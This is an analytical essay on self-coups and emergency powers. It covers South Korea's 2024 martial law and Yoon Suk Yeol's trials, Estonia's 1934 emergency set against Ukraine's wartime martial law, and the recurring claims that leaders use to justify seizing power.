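Article 77 of the 1987 constitution lets a president declare martial law "in time of war, armed conflict or similar national emergency" when troops are needed for military reasons or to maintain public order. Yoon chose the stricter of its two forms, which allows special measures on warrants; freedom of speech, the press, assembly and association; and the powers of the executive and the courts, but does not list the legislature. The president must notify the Assembly without delay and must lift martial law if a majority of all its members request it. Other rules require the cabinet to deliberate first, and the prime minister and the responsible ministers to countersign.

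The Assembly had the same power to end martial law in May 1980, when General Chun Doo-hwan was taking control. Troops occupied the building shortly before members were due to meet, and the members never voted. Unlike Tunisia's Article 80, Article 77 still does not guarantee that parliament will stay in session, and it sets no deadline for the president to comply with a vote to end martial law.

### Yoon's reasons

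Yoon, a former chief prosecutor, won the presidency in 2022 by less than one percentage point and never had a majority in the Assembly. The opposition Democratic Party and its allies increased their lead in the April 2024 election. Yoon mentioned the threat from North Korea in his martial law address, but he spent most of it criticizing the Assembly, which he called a den of criminals. He complained that the opposition kept impeaching officials and had cut his budget, but he did not point to any attack or uprising.

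The Seoul High Court found on 4 December 2026 that Yoon had approved drone flights into North Korea in 2024 to provoke a response that would create the conditions for martial law, as The Korea Times reports in *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). North Korea did not retaliate with force, but Yoon declared martial law anyway. His lawyers maintain that the flights were a response to the thousands of rubbish-carrying balloons that North Korea had sent south. The judgment is a day old and open to appeal. If the finding stands, Yoon went further than Papen, who held back his 1932 decree in Prussia until street violence gave him an excuse.

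### Five minutes with the cabinet

Shortly before the address, Yoon called 11 cabinet members to his office, as Kim Tong-hyung of the Associated Press recounts in ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). Several of them, including Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, later testified that he told them his decision without inviting discussion. The gathering lasted about five minutes. The finance and foreign ministers objected, but there was no vote, and nobody countersigned the declaration.

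Finance Minister Choi Sang-mok received a sheet of paper with instructions to stop funds to the Assembly and find money for an "emergency legislative body". Defence Minister Kim Yong-hyun testified that he had written it and that it concerned emergency economic orders, which the constitution allows under a different article from the one on martial law. That would not explain the instruction to stop the Assembly's funding.

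### The proclamation and the vote

At about eleven o'clock General Park An-su, the army chief whom Yoon had made martial law commander, issued Proclamation No. 1. It banned all political activity, listing the National Assembly first. It also put the media under military control, prohibited strikes and ordered junior doctors to return to work within 48 hours. The doctors, who had nothing to do with anti-state forces, had walked out in February over plans to train more medical students.

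The ban on the Assembly had no basis in Article 77, which lets martial law affect the executive and the courts but not the legislature. It also contradicted the article's last clause, which lets the Assembly ask the president to lift martial law, because the Assembly cannot do so if it is barred from meeting. As in Tunisia, the breach was clear from the constitution's text on the first night.

Police closed the gates of the Assembly before 11 p.m., let members and staff through for about half an hour, and closed them again after receiving the proclamation. Members, including the 67-year-old speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbed the fences to get in. Helicopters landed special forces in the grounds shortly before midnight. Around 12:30 a.m., soldiers broke windows and entered the main building. Staff had piled furniture against the doors, and they sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. Woo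 opened the session at about 12:45. Members shouted at him to hurry, but he waited for the motion to lift martial law to be properly filed so that nobody could dispute the result. At about 1 a.m., all 190 members present voted for the motion, 39 more than the constitution required.

Only 18 of the 190 lawmakers who voted to lift martial law came from Yoon's party, which held 108 seats. Prosecutors charged its floor leader, Choo Kyung-ho, over his changing the party's meeting place several times that evening. A court acquitted him at first instance, according to Han Su-hyeon's (2026) survey of the trials, *'내란 우두머리' 1심 무기징역 윤석열…한덕수는 파기환송*.

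Soldiers began to leave soon after the vote, but Yoon did not announce that he would comply until about 4:30 a.m., three and a half hours after the vote. The cabinet approved the lifting of martial law a few minutes later. Prosecutors allege that during the night Yoon told a commander he could declare martial law a second or third time. Article 77 sets no deadline for lifting martial law, and the cabinet must also deliberate on ending it, so it is hard to say when the delay became unlawful.

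### Soldiers and officials

Prosecutors counted about 1,600 soldiers and 3,100 police at the Assembly, the National Election Commission and other sites. The soldiers and police fired no shots, and nobody died. Unlike Pedro Castillo in Peru, Yoon had arranged military support before he spoke, but only from a few top commanders. Most of the officers under them learned of the plan from television.

Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, head of the Special Warfare Command, testified that Yoon telephoned him at about 12:30 a.m., said the members did not seem to have a quorum yet, and told him to break down the doors and bring out the people inside. His troops did not do so. Yoon denies giving such an order. Kim Yong-hyun testified that the word used was *yowon* (personnel), not *uiwon* (Assembly members), because he wanted soldiers pulled out of a crush. Kwak replied that none of his men were in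 the main building when Yoon called.

Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command described a similar order from his own superior. He told an approaching unit to stop before it crossed the bridge to the island where the Assembly stands. Another colonel in that command, Kim Moon-sang, had already held up the helicopters for about 40 minutes by refusing them permission to enter restricted airspace, because nobody would explain their mission. This may have been the most important delay of the night, because if the special forces had landed at eleven, they could have reached the chamber well before the members had a quorum.

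Others avoided doing as they were told without openly refusing:

- Officers of the Defence Counterintelligence Command, sent to collect the election commission's servers, waited some distance away after the command's own lawyers had objected.
- The deputy head of the National Intelligence Service testified that Yoon told him by telephone to "round them all up". He wrote down part of a list of names and did nothing with it.
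- Ryu Hyuk, an inspector general at the justice ministry, resigned shortly after midnight when he learned that he was attending a meeting on martial law.

Many soldiers and officials did comply. Soldiers from the Defence Intelligence Command entered the election commission without a warrant, took the night staff's phones and photographed the servers. Interior Minister Lee Sang-min passed on an order to cut off power and water to certain news organisations, but nobody carried it out. The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, says he ignored several calls from Yoon demanding the arrest of National Assembly members, but his officers kept the Assembly's gates shut. A court sentenced him to 12 years in prison.

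Much of this evidence comes from people who faced prosecution, or might have, and had good reason to describe themselves as reluctant. But the accounts come from separate units and agree on the main points, and some of the delays, such as the helicopters', were recorded at the time. The Constitutional Court accepted that Yoon had ordered troops to remove lawmakers. It credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who did their duty half-heartedly. It did not count the outcome in Yoon's favour, as The Asia Business Daily notes in *All Justices Unanimously Decide to Remove President Yoon from Office*.

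### Why the Constitutional Court removed Yoon

A first impeachment motion failed on 7 December because nearly all of Yoon's party stayed away from the vote. The second passed a week later with 204 votes, four more than it needed. A Gallup Korea poll that week found 75 percent of the public in favour of impeachment, so Yoon lacked the public support that had helped Fujimori in 1992.

All eight sitting justices of the Constitutional Court voted to remove President Yoon Suk Yeol on 4 April 2025. They first rejected his argument that a court may not review such a political decision. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, they reasoned that impeachment exists to protect the constitutional order from high officials who break the law, and that a court can therefore review a declaration of martial law in an impeachment case.

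The court then examined five acts and found that all of them broke the law. *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, by the South Korean judge Eungi Hong (2025), lists them as the declaration, the sending of troops and police to the Assembly, the proclamation, the search of the election commission and an attempt to track former judges. Several of the findings on the declaration were procedural. Yoon had briefly explained his purpose to the ministers but had given them no chance to state their views, he had no countersignatures, and he never formally notified the Assembly.

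Yoon's main defence was that he had only meant to alert the public to the opposition's abuse of its majority. He had a fair point about the scale of the operation. In a speech on 12 December, he claimed to have sent fewer than 300 soldiers to the Assembly and argued that if he had wanted to paralyse it, he would have acted at a weekend, when members were away, and cut off its electricity first.

The court replied that martial law is lawful only in an actual crisis that the police cannot manage, so the president could not lawfully declare it as a "warning", whatever his motive. It also found that he had done far more than warn, which is the stronger answer to his argument about scale. A warning could only work as he described if the Assembly was free to vote it down, and in that case there was no reason for police to close the gates or for the proclamation to ban the Assembly's work. The small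 number of soldiers fits a badly prepared attempt at least as well as a harmless one.

Yoon's complaint about the Assembly had some basis. The Democratic Party had introduced 22 impeachment motions against officials of his government. The Assembly can impeach a minister or prosecutor by simple majority, and the official is then suspended until the Constitutional Court rules, often months later. The court has rejected most of the cases that reached it. A party with a majority can therefore keep an official suspended for months on weak grounds.

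Hong recounts that the justices accepted part of this, criticising the opposition for repeatedly obstructing the president and failing to seek compromise. But they found that none of it had produced a crisis by 3 December. Only two impeachment cases were pending. The budget cuts had passed a committee but not the full Assembly, and the bills Yoon objected to had not taken effect, because he could veto them. Yoon also suspected election fraud, but the election commission had dealt with most of its security weaknesses before the April 2024 election. He had lawful remedies, including the veto and the Constitutional Court itself, and he had been able to ask voters for a majority in that election. The court held that he could not use soldiers to get round the result, which gave him a smaller share of the seats than he wanted.

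The court's reasoning would apply equally to Fujimori and Saied, who had better evidence of a real emergency. Constitutions provide for obstruction by a legislature, even when it is unfair. If "similar national emergency" included such obstruction, every divided government would be a reason for martial law.

### The missing deliberation and the false document

The first of Yoon's criminal cases to become final concerned procedure. On 9 July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld his seven-year sentence, which the Seoul High Court had raised from five years in April.

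The judges held that cabinet members have a right to deliberate before a president declares martial law, and that Yoon infringed it. ABC News reports that he called nine other members too late or not at all. Because the right belongs to each minister, the consultation rule is more than a formality, and a court can establish a breach by checking who attended and what they were allowed to discuss.

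Yoon was also guilty of falsifying the official proclamation. Days after he lifted martial law, an aide prepared a document to supply the signatures the declaration had lacked. Yoon, Han and Kim Yong-hyun signed it as if they had done so on 3 December, which suggests that they took the countersignature requirement seriously. The document was later destroyed at the request of Han, who feared controversy, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026).

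In the last part of the case, the court found that Yoon had illegally used the Presidential Security Service to resist arrest. On 3 January 2025 the service blocked investigators who came to his residence with a warrant, and they gave up after more than five hours. When they returned on 15 January with a much larger force of police, most of the guards stood aside.

In a separate case, prosecutors accused Yoon of perjury for testifying that he had planned a cabinet meeting before Han suggested one. They said he had first called only six members and then added others at Han's suggestion to reach a quorum. The Supreme Court confirmed his acquittal on 26 November 2026, holding that suspicion is not enough to convict (The Korea Times, *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case*, 2026). The appeals court had thought it likely that he was trying to meet the minimum requirements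 for martial law (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial*, 2026). The acquittal does not contradict the July judgment, because a president can intend to hold a cabinet meeting and still not let anyone deliberate at it.

### The life sentence

South Korean presidents are immune from prosecution in office except for treason and rebellion (often called insurrection in English-language reports). Rebellion means rioting to subvert the constitution, which includes using force to stop a constitutional body from working. On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court convicted Yoon of leading a rebellion and sentenced him to life imprisonment, finding that he had sent troops to paralyse the Assembly and arrest leading politicians. According to Jang Hee-yeon (2026), in *尹 '내란 우두머리' 2심 내년 1월 26일 선고*, he allegedly meant to detain politicians including the speaker;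 Lee Jae-myung, then opposition leader and now president; and Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's own party.

The only alternative to life imprisonment was the death penalty. The judges explained that the plan did not seem very meticulous, that Yoon had tried to limit physical force and that there had been little violence. The special counsel, Cho Eun-suk, has asked for the death penalty again on appeal (The Korea Times, *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law*, 2026). South Korea has not executed anyone since 1997. The appeal hearings ended on 5 November, and the Seoul High Court will rule on 26 January 2027.

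In a 79-minute closing statement, Yoon argued that blocking the Assembly for part of a day could not amount to disabling it for a considerable period. That test comes from the Supreme Court's 1997 ruling upholding Chun Doo-hwan's conviction for rebellion. But the offence depends on what the defendant aimed to do, not on how long he managed it. The proclamation, which banned the Assembly with no end date, is better evidence of that aim than the length of the blockage.

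| Defendant and case | First sentence | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon, rebellion | Life | Appeal ruling due 26 January 2027 |
| Yoon, cabinet rights, false document and resisting arrest | 5 years | 7 years, final |
| Yoon, drone flights | 30 years | 23 years on appeal |
| Yoon, perjury | Acquitted | Acquittal final |
| Kim Yong-hyun, defence minister, rebellion | 30 years | Appeal ruling due 26 January 2027 |
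| Han Duck-soo, prime minister, rebellion | 23 years | 15 years on appeal, then sent back for a new ruling |
| Park Sung-jae, justice minister, rebellion | 25 years | 9 years on appeal |
| Lee Sang-min, interior minister, rebellion | 7 years | 9 years on appeal |

### How far an official may go along

On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court ruled on Han's appeal. All 12 justices agreed, in the court's first ruling on the question, that the events of 3 December were a rebellion (Choi Ki-cheol, 2026, *대법, 12·3 계엄 첫 '내란행위' 판단*). The court cautioned that this did not decide the guilt of Yoon or anyone else whose case was still pending.

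The justices disagreed about Han's conduct before the declaration, when he urged Yoon to hold a cabinet meeting and helped to gather a quorum. Nine found too little evidence that he shared Yoon's aim. He had warned Yoon about the damage to the economy and asked other ministers to dissuade him. The majority also worried that future officials might conclude it was safest never to propose a cabinet meeting. They upheld the findings on his conduct after the declaration, when he pressed ministers to sign and discussed with Lee Sang-min how to carry out the orders against the Assembly and the news organisations.

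Justice Oh Kyeong-mi and two others dissented. Choi quotes their reasoning in a second article, *대법, '한덕수 사건' 파기환송* (2026). They called the events a self-coup, in which the attack on the constitution looks like normal official business, and concluded that following procedure does not show whether an official was working lawfully or taking part in the coup. They also pointed out that Han already had the proclamation before martial law was declared.

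The majority's concern about incentives is reasonable when an official knows only that the president wants martial law, since a real cabinet meeting might have stopped it. The concern is much weaker once the official has read an order banning the Assembly, because a quorum could then do little except make the declaration look lawful. The magazine Hankyoreh 21, in *한덕수 판결, 헌정 파괴의 큰길을 내다* (2026), attacked the ruling as absolving people who cooperate with a coup. That goes too far, because Han still faces punishment for what he did after Yoon had spoken. But most of the help a self-coup needs from lawyers and ministers comes earlier, while the documents are still drafts.

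## Estonia 1934 and Ukraine since 2022: emergencies that answered a threat

Yoon Suk Yeol could not point to any attack or uprising, so South Korea's judges easily found that there was no emergency. Judging an emergency is harder when the government can name a danger that reasonable people fear. In March 1934 Konstantin Päts, Estonia's acting head of state, declared a state of emergency against a far-right movement that seemed close to winning power. In February 2022 Ukraine's President Volodymyr Zelensky declared martial law on the morning that Russia invaded. Both governments postponed elections. Estonia's democracy did not survive, while Ukraine's parliament still votes on every extension of martial law.

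### The Vaps movement

Estonia's constitution of 1920 gave most power to a single-chamber parliament, the Riigikogu, and created no separate head of state. The government changed five times in 1932 and 1933, during the Great Depression, and many voters blamed the parties. The League of Veterans of the War of Independence turned their anger into a mass movement. Former soldiers had founded the League in 1929 to look after veterans of the 1918–20 war, but it soon let others join. It attacked corruption, Marxism and weak parliamentary government, and called for a strong executive. It was popularly known as the Vaps movement, from a nickname that Kasekamp (1996) compares to "commies" for communists in *The Politics of Popular Initiative*.

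After voters rejected two of parliament's own proposals for a stronger executive, the Veterans used a petition to put their amendment to a referendum in October 1933. The amendment won 73 percent of the votes cast and the support of 56 percent of all eligible citizens. It halved parliament to 50 seats and created a powerful, directly elected head of state, the State Elder, who could issue decrees with the force of law in cases of "urgent state necessity". It left the constitution's civil liberties unchanged. Päts supported it, as did Johan Laidoner, a retired general who had commanded the army in the war of independence.

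Päts then formed a transitional government, whose main task was to put the new rules into effect, including elections for State Elder and parliament within a hundred days of 24 January 1934. He was also a candidate for State Elder and was doing badly. Each candidate needed 10,000 signatures. By 11 March the Veterans' candidate, General Andres Larka, had 52,436, Laidoner 18,220, Päts 8,969 and the socialist August Rei 2,786, according to Kenkmann in *No Sensational Disclosures*. Larka's lead suggested that he might win outright in the first round, although signatures are a poor guide to votes and several foreign diplomats expected a second round.

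### 12 March 1934

On 12 March Päts declared a nationwide state of emergency for six months. He made Laidoner commander-in-chief, a post that the constitution reserved for war or mobilisation. Men from the army's training schools occupied the centre of Tallinn, the capital. Police arrested several hundred leading Veterans across the country, and the government shut down their league. According to Kenkmann (2024), in *Autoritaarrežiimi areng Eestis aastatel 1934–1940*, Rei helped to organise the operation, so three of the four candidates took part in removing the fourth.

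Nobody resisted. Supporters inside the state had been warning the Veterans' leaders since February, but the leaders decided to do nothing. They reasoned that nobody could accuse them of a crime, so any crackdown would be brief and bring them good publicity.

Päts told parliament on 15 March that the Veterans had been planning to seize power, and that civil war and danger from abroad would have followed. He added that the people were suffering from a "serious illness" and had lost the right to take part in deciding matters of state. Parliament approved the emergency the next day with no votes against. On 19 March he postponed both elections until the emergency ended. The government also halted the activities of all parties, including those that had just supported him, and censored the press.

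The declaration had a reasonable legal form. The constitution and a 1930 act allowed a state of emergency, and the Veterans' amendment had not changed those rules, so Kenkmann concludes that Päts could have staged the same coup before the amendment took effect. But Konstantin Trakman, who later prosecuted the Veterans, had written in 1930 that a decision to declare an emergency must be based on objective facts and a serious danger.

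Postponing the elections by decree had much less legal support. In January 1934 the jurist Johannes Klesment had published an article explaining that a State Elder's decrees could not deal with elections at all. He then probably drafted many of the new regime's restrictions on civil rights, and in 1937 he published a detailed argument that the postponement had been lawful.

### The silent parliament

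On 7 September 1934 Päts extended the emergency by a year, which postponed the elections again. Parliament met for an extraordinary session on 28 September. When members began to criticise the government, Päts had the session cut short on 2 October. Three days later Kaarel Einbund, the deputy prime minister, said parliament was in a "silent state", and Estonians came to call the years until 1940 the Era of Silence. Päts stopped convening parliament without dissolving it and made laws himself, using the decree power that the Veterans had designed for an elected head of state.

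In 1937 Päts replaced the constitution through a National Assembly, a procedure that the existing constitution did not provide for. Most of the opposition boycotted the assembly's election, and he allowed no referendum on the new constitution. In April 1938 an electoral college made him president; he was the only candidate. Many Estonians had expected the emergency to end with the new constitution, but he extended it in September 1938 and September 1939. A new parliament with a loyal majority approved both extensions.

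Estonia's state of emergency remained in force after Soviet troops occupied the country in June 1940. A government chosen by Moscow inherited the emergency powers, a highly centralised state and a population without free parties. Kenkmann argues that this made the takeover considerably easier. Päts signed the new government's laws until he left office.

### Did the Veterans plan a coup?

Päts's defenders call 12 March a pre-emptive coup. Eduard Laaman, a newspaper editor close to Päts, wrote in the 1930s that the Veterans intended to rule as dictators and had prepared to seize power by force if necessary. Many Estonian historians in exile and several Western ones adopted a version of this view. The political scientist Juan Linz thought the alternative to the coup was an undemocratic system in which a fascist movement would play an important role. Söödor (2002), reviewing Kasekamp's later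 book, *The Radical Right in Interwar Estonia*, argues that Päts and Laidoner may have been telling the truth and that Laidoner may have received intelligence about the threat.

There is little evidence of a plot, and the authorities found none in their own investigation. At a trial in June 1935, a court convicted 37 Veterans only of conducting a bitter political fight that endangered public security, and gave them short suspended sentences. The lack of documents proves little, because the league's leaders expected a ban and had ordered most of its records destroyed. But the police had 15 months to question the leaders, and the government had good reason to publish anything they found.

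Foreign diplomats did not believe Päts either. The German ambassador told Berlin that the real reason was the Veterans' good prospects in the election. The Latvian ambassador thought the Veterans would have had a motive for a coup only if they had lost. Kenkmann shows that nearly all the diplomats' information came from the Veterans' opponents, which makes the diplomats' doubts more persuasive. By 1 March Päts had told Britain's ambassador that he meant to put a stop to the Veterans once he had "sufficient facts and power", so he seems to have decided to suppress them before he had the evidence.

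The Veterans plotted to overthrow the government in 1935, with help from the Finnish far right. Some of them were evidently willing to use force once they could no longer compete legally. But a plot formed after more than a year of repression is weak evidence of what they were planning in March 1934, when they expected to win an election.

Nobody can know how the Veterans would have governed. The historian Ernst Nolte counted them as fascists, and as the only fascist group to legally win an absolute majority of the popular vote. Kasekamp concludes that they resembled fascist movements in many ways but differed in important ones. Some former Veterans later held prominent posts in the administration under Nazi occupation. An Estonian democrat in 1934, a year after Hitler took office, had good reason to worry about giving such a movement a presidency with broad decree powers.

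Even if this fear was well founded, it justified much less than Päts did. It might have justified surveillance, arrests of people preparing violence, or a ban on the league, which the theory of militant democracy would allow. It did not justify silencing the other parties or governing without parliament long after the police had broken the movement. Kenkmann argues that even on the most generous assumptions, the danger certainly did not last until 1938. Finland had a comparable problem with the far-right Lapua movement, but after the movement's supporters staged an armed revolt in 1932, the government banned it and still held a parliamentary election in 1933.

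Some historians defend Päts by arguing that he gave people what they wanted. Ago Raudsepp argued in 2020 that voters had asked for less parliament and fewer parties, and that Päts offered both. The objection is that Päts kept only the parts of the 1933 amendment that strengthened the executive. The same voters had approved direct elections for a new head of state and parliament, but he never held them.

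Päts therefore ended Estonian democracy, whether or not Larka would have done so. Estonians still disagree about how to remember the coup. In 2018 parliament refused to rehabilitate the Veterans, and in 2022 President Alar Karis attended the unveiling of a monument to Päts in Tallinn. On 30 September 2026 parliament passed a statement condemning the 1934 coup and the silencing of the Riigikogu.

### Martial law in Ukraine

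Russian forces attacked Ukraine from several directions on 24 February 2022, so its government did not have to prove that the country was in danger. President Zelensky declared 30 days of martial law, and parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, approved his decree the same day.

Under Ukraine's constitution, the president may declare martial law when there is a threat of attack or a danger to the country's independence, but parliament must vote on the decree within two days. Members assemble for the vote without being summoned. Under a 2015 law on martial law, the decree must state how long martial law will last and list every constitutional right it restricts.

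Ukrainian law does not limit how long a period of martial law can last or how many times it can be extended. The only limit is the end date in each decree, and the president needs parliament's approval to continue martial law past that date. The first two extensions lasted 30 days each, and every extension since May 2022 has lasted 90 days.

Parliament's approval has not always been a formality. In November 2018, after Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait, President Petro Poroshenko proposed 60 days of martial law. An election was due in the spring, and members suspected that he wanted to delay it. He had to accept 30 days in ten regions, and parliament confirmed the election date at the same sitting. Martial law expired on time, and Poroshenko lost the election to Zelensky.

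Ukraine's parliament and courts keep their ordinary powers under martial law. Parliament can still pass laws and dismiss ministers. The constitution protects the right to challenge the authorities in court even in wartime, and the 2015 law forbids creating special courts. Nobody may amend the constitution until martial law ends, so Zelensky could not lawfully change it as Päts changed Estonia's in 1937.

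The restrictions are still severe. They include limits on movement and assembly, compulsory labour and the seizure of private property (h.ua, *Рада продовжила воєнний стан і загальну мобілізацію до 29 січня 2027 року*, 2026). Most men of military age may not leave the country.

### Ukraine's postponed elections

The legal basis for postponing elections is stronger for parliament than for the president. If parliament's term expires under martial law, Ukraine's constitution keeps its members in office until a parliament elected after martial law ends holds its first meeting. This applies to the parliament elected in 2019, which would otherwise have faced an election in October 2023.

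Zelensky's five-year term ran out in May 2024, and the constitution does not explicitly extend a president's term under martial law. The 2015 law bans presidential, parliamentary and local elections while martial law is in force. Critics argue that an ordinary law cannot prolong a term fixed by the constitution, but the constitution also says that a president serves until the newly elected president takes office, which is the stronger argument. Parliament passed the ban four years before Zelensky came to power, so he did not write it. In February 2025 parliament passed a resolution confirming his authority, a day after a first attempt fell short of the votes it needed.

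A wartime election would also face practical obstacles. Polling stations would be targets. Experts ask how soldiers, millions of refugees and people from the occupied territories would vote, according to The New Indian Express' *Zelensky rejects wartime elections, says would 'split' Ukraine* (2026). If many of these people were left out, the winner's legitimacy would also be open to doubt.

A wartime vote may still be possible, and some Ukrainians want one. In August 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, called for an election. Schneid's *Zelenskyy Faces Pressure to Hold Elections. What Stands in the Way?* (2026) describes his call as a direct challenge to Zelensky. Zelensky answered that elections now would be "a tsunami for the country that will split Ukraine", as quoted in New Vision's *Zelensky rejects wartime elections, says would 'split' Ukraine* (2026). That is a weaker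 argument than the difficulty of voting under fire, because elections divide people in peacetime too. New Vision reports that the suspension of elections still has wide public support.

On 26 October 2026 Ukraine's parliament extended martial law until 29 January 2027, with 293 votes in favour, according to Центр журналистских расследований's *Рада продлила военное положение и мобилизацию еще на 90 дней* (2026). The extension, the 21st since the invasion, needed 226 votes to pass. h.ua reports one vote against.

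### Criticism at home and abroad

Vladimir Putin has said since 2024 that Zelensky is no longer a legitimate president, and in February 2025 President Donald Trump called Zelensky "a dictator without elections". Putin's complaint deserves little weight because he could remove the main obstacle to an election by stopping the invasion. Trump's description omits that the constitution forbids replacing parliament in wartime and that parliament keeps renewing martial law.

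Critics inside Ukraine have more specific complaints, mostly about the treatment of Zelensky's rivals. In March 2022 the government suspended 11 parties that it accused of links to Russia, including the largest opposition party in parliament. Courts later banned them, although their members of parliament kept their seats. The main television channels have broadcast a joint news programme since the invasion began, and in April 2022 three channels sympathetic to Poroshenko lost their place on the digital network. In February 2025 Zelensky imposed sanctions on Poroshenko, which froze his assets without a trial. The invasion explains the action against parties with ties to Moscow much better than it explains the sanctions on a former president who supports the war effort.

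Parliament has also helped Zelensky to weaken other checks. In July 2025 it passed a law that put Ukraine's two main anti-corruption bodies under the control of the prosecutor general, and he signed it the same day. Martial law had made this abuse easier to attempt, but it could still be reversed. Thousands of people protested in Kyiv and other cities despite the restrictions on gatherings, and the European Union objected. Zelensky then submitted a new bill to restore the bodies' independence, and parliament passed it nine days after the first law.

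### How the two emergencies compare

| | Estonia, 1934–1940 | Ukraine, since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Reality of the threat | No evidence of the alleged coup plot; a real chance that the Veterans would win the election | A full-scale invasion |
| Who could end the emergency | Parliament in theory, but Päts stopped convening it in October 1934 | The president at any time; parliament by refusing an extension |
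| Rivals | Veterans' leaders arrested; all parties inactive | Most parties active, with restrictions; no elections |
| Time limit | Six months, then repeated extensions until 1940 | 30 days, later 90, with a vote in parliament each time |

The two threats differed in kind as well as in how well the governments could prove them. Päts feared most that the Veterans would win the election, so postponing it stopped them. He was also one of the candidates they were likely to beat. In Ukraine, postponing elections does not stop the invading army. Zelensky also gains from the delay, since he keeps an office he might lose, but the reasons for it would hold for any president.

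On 16 March 1934 the Riigikogu endorsed Päts's emergency without opposition, much as the Rada endorsed Zelensky's. The difference appeared that autumn, when the Riigikogu began to criticise Päts and he silenced it. Parliament's approval is reassuring only while members remain free to refuse it, so requiring approval repeatedly is a much better safeguard than requiring it once.

Ukraine's safeguard is also flawed, because members of the Rada keep their seats for as long as martial law lasts and so have a personal interest in extending it. The 293 votes in October are therefore weaker evidence of independent judgment than they would otherwise be. The failed first vote on Zelensky's authority is slightly better evidence, although parliament passed the resolution the next day.

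The length of an emergency does not settle the matter either. By the end of January 2027, Ukraine's will have lasted almost five years, compared with a little over six in Estonia, and parliament will have renewed it far more often. Short renewable terms give someone other than the president a regular opportunity to end an emergency, though they do not guarantee that it will be short.

A real threat can justify emergency powers, but it does not make every use of them legitimate. Even if the Estonian police had found a genuine plot in 1934, it would not have justified six years without free elections. Zelensky would be carrying out a self-coup if he shut down the Rada, even though the invasion is real. Whether the danger exists is therefore a separate question from how far the measures go, whether rivals remain free, and whether others can end the emergency.

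Comparing two cases chosen for their contrast cannot show which safeguard matters most. Ukraine depends on governments and lenders that care about its democratic institutions, whereas the coup in Estonia did almost no harm to its foreign relations. Ukraine's parliament may have kept its role because of the constitution, foreign pressure, public protest or the unity that an invasion can produce. The comparison also cannot show how often governments abuse emergencies that begin with a real threat. Ukraine's emergency is not over, so nobody yet knows whether its government will hold free elections when martial law ends.

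## The claims that recur and why people accept them

Leaders who carry out self-coups use much of the same language as leaders who face real emergencies, and many people who value democracy approve. Konstantin Päts justified his 1934 self-coup by telling Estonia's parliament that conspirators were about to seize the state. In 2022 Volodymyr Zelensky was responding to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Both said their country needed emergency powers to survive, and both parliaments agreed within days.

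### Six recurring claims

The Yoon and Fujimori quotations below come from *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy* (Bor and Mazepus, 2026), which collects examples of leaders who claimed to be saving democracy while they attacked its institutions.

| Claim | One leader's version | Use in lawful emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| An internal enemy is about to destroy the state | Germany, 1933: "a defensive measure against Communist acts of violence that endanger the state" | Common; de Gaulle faced a real revolt by generals in 1961 |
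| The legislature or the courts have betrayed the people | Guatemala, 1993: corrupt politicians were blackmailing the executive | Rare |
| The leader is the guardian of the constitution | South Korea, 2024: to "protect the Republic of Korea's freedom, democracy, and constitutional order" | Common |
| The measure is temporary | Peru, 2022: Castillo would "temporarily" dissolve Congress | Almost universal |
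| A legal article authorises it | Tunisia, 2021: Article 80 | Almost universal |
| A purer democracy will follow | Peru, 1992: the start of a search for "a legitimate and effective democracy" | Rare |

Presidents who declare an emergency ordinarily name an enemy, present themselves as guardians, promise that the measures will end and cite a legal article. Some constitutions encourage them to see themselves as guardians. Article 5 of France's constitution requires the president to see that the constitution is respected. Article 72 of Tunisia's, which Saied cited when he dissolved parliament, contained a similar duty. But a duty to protect the constitution does not specify what powers the president has to carry it out.

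When Lincoln, de Gaulle and Zelensky took emergency powers, they did not accuse the legislature of betraying the people or promise a better system of government afterwards. A president who needs parliament to extend an emergency can't easily call its members criminals, and a president who says he is defending the existing constitution has no obvious reason to offer a new one.

The promise of a purer democracy also conflicts with the promise that the measures are temporary, which implies that the old institutions will return. Fujimori made both promises in the same address, so the Congress he said he was dissolving "temporarily" was never going to come back.

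Promising more democracy is an old way to justify a self-coup. When Louis-Napoléon dissolved the French National Assembly in December 1851, he announced in the same decree that he was restoring universal male suffrage, which the Assembly had restricted the year before. Leaders in the 1930s used this justification less. Hitler openly despised parliamentary democracy, and Päts told parliament that the people were too ill to help decide matters of state. Since then, openly anti-democratic language has become much rarer. Even the colonels who ruled Greece from 1967 to 1974 spoke of restoring democracy. Bor and Mazepus cite research finding that autocrats now stress the importance of democracy more than leaders of democracies do.

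### How soldiers justify coups

The most systematic data on how people justify seizing power concern military coups. For *Coups, Justification, and Democracy*, Yukawa, Kushima and Hidaka (2019) searched news archives for the reasons that leaders of all 106 successful coups between 1975 and 2014 gave on radio, on television or to reporters. They sorted these into eight categories, including democracy, the economy, poor governance and domestic disorder, and one coup could fall into several. The "democracy" category covered coups whose leaders said they were acting for democracy, human rights or the rule of law, or against dictatorship.

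The leaders of 99 of the 106 coups gave a public reason. They rarely mentioned the army's own grievances, although these are a common cause of coups. In Bangladesh in 1982 and Sierra Leone in 1997, officers overthrew presidents who had threatened the army's position, but gave democracy and corruption as their reasons.

Coup leaders cited democracy much more often after the Cold War. General Sani Abacha of Nigeria took part in coups before and after it ended. In 1985 he blamed the government for mismanaging the economy and letting living standards fall. In 1993 he promised to "enthrone a lasting and true democracy", then ruled as a dictator until he died in 1998. Both coups grew out of rivalries among senior officers, so his new justification probably reflected what he thought people wanted to hear more than a change in his motives.

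Yukawa and colleagues think that foreign governments and international organisations were an important part of the audience. Foreign criticism of coups increased from the late 1980s, and critics condemned 39 of the 47 criticised coups as undemocratic. Some coup leaders were aware of the change. Ibrahim Baré Maïnassara, who seized power in Niger in 1996, said he knew that the coup "would not win us applause internationally". This makes the explanation plausible, but Yukawa and colleagues concede that they have not fully established that foreign criticism caused the change in language.

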